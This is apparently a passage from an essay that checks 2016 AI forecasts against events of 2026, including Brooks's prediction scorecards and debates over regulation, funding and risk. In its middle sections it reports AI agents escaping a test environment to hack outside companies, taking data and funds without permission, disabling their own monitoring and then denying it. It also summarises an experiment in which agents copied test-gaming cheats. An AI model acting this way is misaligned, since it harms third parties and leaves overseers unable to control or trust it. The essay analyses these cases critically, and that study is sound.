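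Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the new report's 12 main conclusions, several of which are in some tension with the 2016 text. The new panel wrote that AI was transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, "all fields that were believed to be beyond its reach". It called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said few people had predicted where AI would be now. It expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues.

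AI100's remark that "few people predicted" this is true, but it is kind to AI100's own record. The 2016 panel had assured readers that superhuman robots were probably impossible and that every application needed its own careful construction, which badly misled anyone who relied on it as a guide to software up to 2030. Many of the people who gave warnings were also surprised by the speed. Bostrom had thought in 2014 that Go might take another decade, and the researchers in his surveys gave human-level machines even odds only by 2040. But he had presented his dates as uncertain and warned that progress might be fast, so the surprise did less damage to his case.

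The 2026 panel also credited the main advances of the past five years to *scaling*, building AI systems with ever more data and computing power. According to the Lamarr Institute's announcement, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (2026), scaling "is running into data and compute constraints". Developers are running short of new, high-quality data, and the computing power for the largest models costs too much. The panel therefore expected progress to come from cleverer algorithms, smaller models and *inference-time compute*, the computing power a finished model uses on each question, for example to try several approaches and check them before it answers. This judgement may be tested soon.

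Growth in one of these ingredients appears to have slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But 2.5-fold a year is still very fast. AI progress itself did not appear to be stalling in the autumn of 2026, though a reader might conclude from Constantin's headline that it was. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results came out five weeks before the report. Two weeks after it, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under given limits.

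None of this contradicts the panel, which had written that the frontier was shifting, not that it had stopped. A model can get better at proofs by spending longer on each one, even if nobody can find more text to train it on. But the case is a warning against forecasting AI progress from a single input, as Atkinson did with chips in 2016. The panel seems to have known how quickly its own judgements might age, since it wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

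### Brooks's scorecard

Few of the critics gave dates that anyone could check, but Rodney Brooks gave dozens. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, with dates that ran to 2050. Brooks (2022) explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to hype. He had seen some people fear that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear and others hope that roads would soon be safe, and he thought both groups expected change too soon.

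*Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* (2023), a forum post, explains the three labels Brooks uses for his predictions. "BY" means by a given year, "NET" means no earlier than that year, and "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defined as after 1 January 2050. Every New Year's Day he marks the predictions that have reached their dates. He has now scored everything dated before 2030, which leaves 19 predictions, five of them NIML. He had already marked one NIML prediction early, about the Hyperloop, Musk's idea for sending passengers through tubes at very high speed, when the last company working on it closed.

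Brooks's practice of publicly scoring his predictions is far better than calling something "a long, long way off", because readers can see when he is wrong. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has separate sections for what he nearly got wrong and for surprises he had missed in 2018.

A good score still needs careful interpretation, because someone who writes "no earlier than" beside every new technology will do well in any field where most things are late, as cars and rockets usually are. The method is weakest when something arrives early, as general software did. Brooks has also made forecasts outside the dated list. In his January 2024 scorecard, which the Los Angeles Times quoted, he warned that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Nearly three years later, AI100's panel described investment in AI as unprecedented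 in scale and speed. The panel also noted fears of a financial bubble, so a winter may still come, but later than he suggested.

In 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the following ten years. One of them, given in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks 2026), is that the success of self-driving cars in the United States will depend on only two companies, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. He thinks the key measure is how often a person has to intervene. This is a useful addition to the count of trips, because a company that needs someone in a control room to help each taxi every few minutes is still paying a driver's wage. If one person can look after a hundred taxis, the company saves on wages and taxi drivers' jobs are under threat.

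### Forecasts that are still open

Several of the critics' forecasts have years left to run.

| Forecast | Made in | Open until |
|---|---|---|
| AI100: traffic jams become obsolete in a typical North American city | 2016 | 2030 |
| White House: machines "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years | 2016 | 2036 |
| 74 of Etzioni's 80 respondents: no superintelligence within 25 years | 2016 | 2041 |
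| Brooks: with spectacular luck, AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" after thirty years' work | 2014 | 2044 |
| Brooks: five developments "not in my lifetime" | 2018 | 2050 |
| ITIF: fully autonomous machines "more like a century than a decade" away | 2015 | About 2070 |
| Atkinson: general AI in the next century about as likely as an asteroid destroying the earth | 2018 | 2118 |

AI100's forecast about traffic jams will almost certainly be wrong, because four years is not long enough to rebuild a city's transport around driverless cars. Of the other forecasts, the White House's is the most likely to fail, since it has ten years left and the leading models already match people at a good deal of office work. Brooks's lizard forecast may never be settled, because nobody has agreed on a test for a lizard's intentions.

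Nearly all the remaining forecasts are that something will *not* happen by a given date. A breakthrough next year could refute most of them at once, but none can be confirmed until its deadline passes. Atkinson's prediction about jobs is not in the table because he gave it no deadline. It could fail in any year, but there is no date on which it would be confirmed.

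## How the critics' arguments about risk have held up

Some of the critics' arguments did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive. The critics expected it to remain a tool under its users' control, and they thought nobody would build it unless it was safe. They also warned that alarm would lead to bad laws and AI would lose its funding, and that fear of superintelligence would distract from harms already happening. Events in 2026 bear on all four arguments, most directly on the first.

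### Tools that did what nobody asked

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their score on a test of cybersecurity skills.

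That September OpenAI published six cases under a new disclosure framework. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) described them as the company's first reports of that kind. By 16 October the list had grown to 19, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical, but the model went ahead. A few days later OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks. One of them then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its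 AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Other companies have had similar trouble. METR, a research group that tests AI models, includes 21 cases from Anthropic's own reports on its models in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. A model made by Zuckerberg's company, Meta, hacked another company in the summer of 2026.

These cases don't show that an AI wanted anything for itself, since the agents were working on tasks that people had given them. But they took data, money and access that nobody had offered them, so the tool argument can fail even if AI has no aims of its own. Yoshua Bengio, who had once suggested that AI might hit a wall of complexity, thought training could explain the Hugging Face case. He wrote that when an automated grader misses a cheat, it still gives the reward, and "such cheats become more likely next time." This is reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues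 had illustrated in 2016 with a robot that covers up a mess.

A defender of the tool argument can reply that many tools are faulty and that their makers repair them. OpenAI did tighten its security and monitoring, and by December 2026 nobody had lost control of an AI on anything like the scale Musk and Hawking feared. But Bostrom expected catastrophe only from systems much more capable than these. If both sides expected no catastrophe by 2026, its absence can't show which was right.

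The incidents are mildly encouraging in that the agents misbehaved early and left a written record of their reasoning, whereas an AI following Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would behave well until it was strong enough to win. If later systems do the same as these agents, people will get the early warnings that Obama and Etzioni hoped for. But the four cases that OpenAI added in October had all happened in June, and it had not learned of three of them until August or September. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests of a newer model, Astra, written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before.

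A rate can't be calculated from the nineteen cases because OpenAI has not published how many tasks its agents finished without incident. Nineteen is also a minimum, since OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

### An experiment on cheating

An experiment can show what caused the behaviour, which incident reports can't. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the test might expect 7 when the correct result is 8, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated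 if they wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, instead of failing the test or reporting it.

In some experiments the agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results from several experiments with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
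|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |

The habit also carried over to new problems. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to another problem, this time with nothing in the shared record, 70% of them cheated there too. The figure was 32% for agents that had also had nothing to look at the first time. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

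Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted a single cheater in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came in time. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them. That number fell to 12 when one teammate posted a warning and to 2 when two did. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

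These results cast doubt on the idea that a developer can test an AI thoroughly and then rely on it like a drill. The model and the rule stayed the same, but an agent that almost always behaved well alone almost always cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Andrew Moore had told the White House workshop in 2016 that extensive testing was the best protection against unintended results. Vaid's experiments suggest that such tests have to include the other agents an AI will work with.

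A defender of the tool view could blame the people who wrote the instructions. One sentence telling agents that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, without any example to copy. The rule the agents were given conflicted with their measure of success. This is a fair defence of the agents, but it doesn't help the tool argument much, because Bostrom warned about goals that leave out what people meant.

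The study also has narrower limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and cheating on a test is very different from resisting control. Results also differed between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Better training may explain this, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

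### Whether anyone would build an unsafe system

Atkinson wrote in 2016 that "we would never build them unless they are largely safe". OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 partly supports this claim. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped part of its training for two weeks, and in August it put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It also delayed Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

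But by 9 September, OpenAI had released Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist thought no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI behave as people intend) well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for long. Atkinson had not considered that a developer might say this and still continue its work.

Competition is the usual explanation. In New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell said that the chief executive of each of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the chief executive (Fortune, 2026). This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. The same month, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training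 if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's pause shows that the dilemma is not absolute, since a company can slow down alone for a few weeks. Atkinson could still say that the models on sale are "largely safe", because most people who use them come to no harm. But his argument depended on the builders knowing this in advance, and OpenAI found out what its agents had done only by reviewing its records months later.

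### Money, laws and data centres

The prediction that alarm would deprive AI of funding has proved badly wrong. By Castro's figures, American AI start-ups received $2.39 billion in venture capital in 2015. By July 2026, Axios was calling the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and tied roughly 40% of the stock market to AI. Warnings about AI grew louder throughout that period. Investment might have been higher without them, but they may also have attracted some of it. People whom the critics would have called alarmists helped create two of the leading AI companies. Musk backed OpenAI in 2015 while warning about AI, and Amodei, who shared many of those fears, later co-founded Anthropic.

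Atkinson's fear of regulation has held up better. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and ITIF would count it as the kind of precaution it had warned about. But the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, mainly to protect people's safety and rights from uses such as biased hiring software. Legislators later added duties for developers of the most capable general models, and the public warnings of 2023 may have contributed to that addition.

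American laws have been less strict. California passed one in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover" the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI. It still improvised restrictions twice in the summer of 2026, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported. Years of warnings about extinction had not moved officials to act, but they feared cyberattacks after Anthropic showed that Mythos could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.

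The public backlash that Atkinson predicted did arrive, but it was over data centres rather than superintelligence. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some of these voters may also have feared superintelligence without saying so, but the data centres' water use did not depend on warnings like those in Bostrom's book.

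In August, Zuckerberg responded to the same complaints from data centres' neighbours in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long public letter. He promised that the company would build its own power supply wherever it invested and restore more water than it used by 2030. He also mentioned that tax revenue from a Meta data centre had paid for a $50,000 bonus for teachers in a Louisiana parish.

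One proposal does fit Atkinson's prediction closely. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose aim comes directly from the warnings. The bill was still only a proposal more than ten years after ITIF called the warnings a threat to research.

### Attention to present harms

Crawford's argument that fear of superintelligence distracts people from present harms went untested for years. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested it with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and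 lost jobs. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people have a fixed supply of worry. But Crawford was also complaining about money and conferences, and an experiment with headlines can't show how a foundation would otherwise have spent its money. Legislatures also have limited time, even if their members can worry about two things at once. The ballot measures suggest that voters still cared about local problems in a year when people were talking more than ever about losing control of AI.

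The two kinds of harm have also become harder to separate. If an agent takes hospital data without permission, the incident is both a privacy problem today and a small failure of control. Anyone who wants to prevent either has a reason to find out why the agent did it.

### What the critics say now

ITIF has changed its tone more than its policy. Castro, who opened its 2015 panel as a vice president, is now its president. In a statement on the Sanders and Casar bill, ITIF (2026) repeated the opportunity-cost argument, calling a ban "a profound mistake" that would hold back medicine, science and lower prices. But Castro also acknowledged "real questions that policymakers should continue to take seriously", whereas ITIF had earlier presented concerns about AI as a list of myths.

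Etzioni still argues that AI is a tool. Early in 2026, he rejected a claim by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft that AI was becoming a new digital species. "These are still tools," he told GeekWire. "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf." Etzioni had co-founded a company that makes agents, and his main complaint was that they were unreliable. One request saved him an hour and a half of work, and a nearly identical one produced garbage. He also called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a "security nightmare". Unreliability makes agents less controllable as well as less useful as tools. The interview and Brooks's latest annual scorecard, published that January, both came before the summer's disclosures.

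Ng's position has hardly changed since the disclosures. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* had called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". In a March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction but deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organisations that surveyed the public to find messages that would turn it against AI. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, at a conference that August, he accepted that AI brought cybersecurity risks but rejected talk of generative AI "becoming a separate species" that might seize control of the world. He also described a harm of alarm that Atkinson had not considered. A high school student had told him she was depressed because ChatGPT wrote so well that she saw no point in trying.

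Ng's best current argument is about who gives the warnings. In 2016 they came mostly from philosophers and celebrities. Now they also come from companies that sell AI, and he accused those companies of using fear to win laws against *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Such laws would remove cheap competitors. They could also hurt defenders. Zuckerberg wrote that Hugging Face had used openly available models to repair its systems after a security incident. If only a few companies are allowed to hold the strongest models, everyone else depends on those companies behaving well, and the incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that they will.

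This is a serious argument against one remedy, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because a company can exaggerate a real risk for profit. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the stage with Ng and has no model to sell, thought there was "a lot to worry about". He pointed out that the tobacco industry had not wanted regulation either. He compared regulation to a car's steering wheel, and said the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation was the brakes.

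### Zuckerberg's superintelligence

Zuckerberg has changed his view of how far off advanced AI is more than any of the other critics. In 2016 he said people were nowhere near understanding how intelligence works. On 30 July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight", citing the fact that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence of their own. In two sentences on safety, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would therefore have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it released openly.

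In his letter of August 2026, he took the control problem more seriously, though he still found it surprising that so many AI developers talked of "doom". He described the danger that AI could gain enough power to put humanity "in peril". He proposed a balance of power in which billions of people have agents that compete with and check one another. He argued that the courts would be unfair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everybody had one. He also said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety standards for its models, because he did not think he should decide alone.

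The lawyer example works only if both sides obey the judge and the loser survives to appeal. Zuckerberg himself also raised a harder problem, which is that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If it ran on 2% of the world's computing power, it would have the equivalent of 2 × 100 = 200 units, against 98 for everybody else combined. He proposed that companies give most of their computing power to people's own goals and a minority to self-improvement. By his own figure, this fails unless people's agents receive the improvements almost as soon as the self-improving system does, or several rival systems reach that point together.

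Zuckerberg also argued that if billions of people came to use and scrutinise personal agents, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But popularity shows only that agents behave well enough in ordinary use, and Bostrom expected the same of a weak AI with the wrong goal. Agents also don't necessarily check each other. In most of Vaid's teams they copied an accepted cheat, though those agents were working together and Zuckerberg's would be competing.

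*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Aguirre, the president of FLI, who asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". The article appeared days after news that Meta's own model had hacked another company.

### Company leaders who wanted to slow down

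Sam Altman of OpenAI had been a leading advocate of building AI quickly. He said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later argued that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to strengthen its defences. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Both companies were responding to what they had seen in their own systems, which nobody could have done in 2016.

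Neither Altman nor Amodei had become a consistent opponent of rapid AI development. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to be on both sides of the divide, and Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests but not a blanket ban on open-weight models. The administration objected that America couldn't pause because China would not.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the laboratory employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in late July 2026 wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. The signers, some of whom worked for Zuckerberg at Meta, wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Musk had told the governors much the same in July 2017, eight days before Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible.
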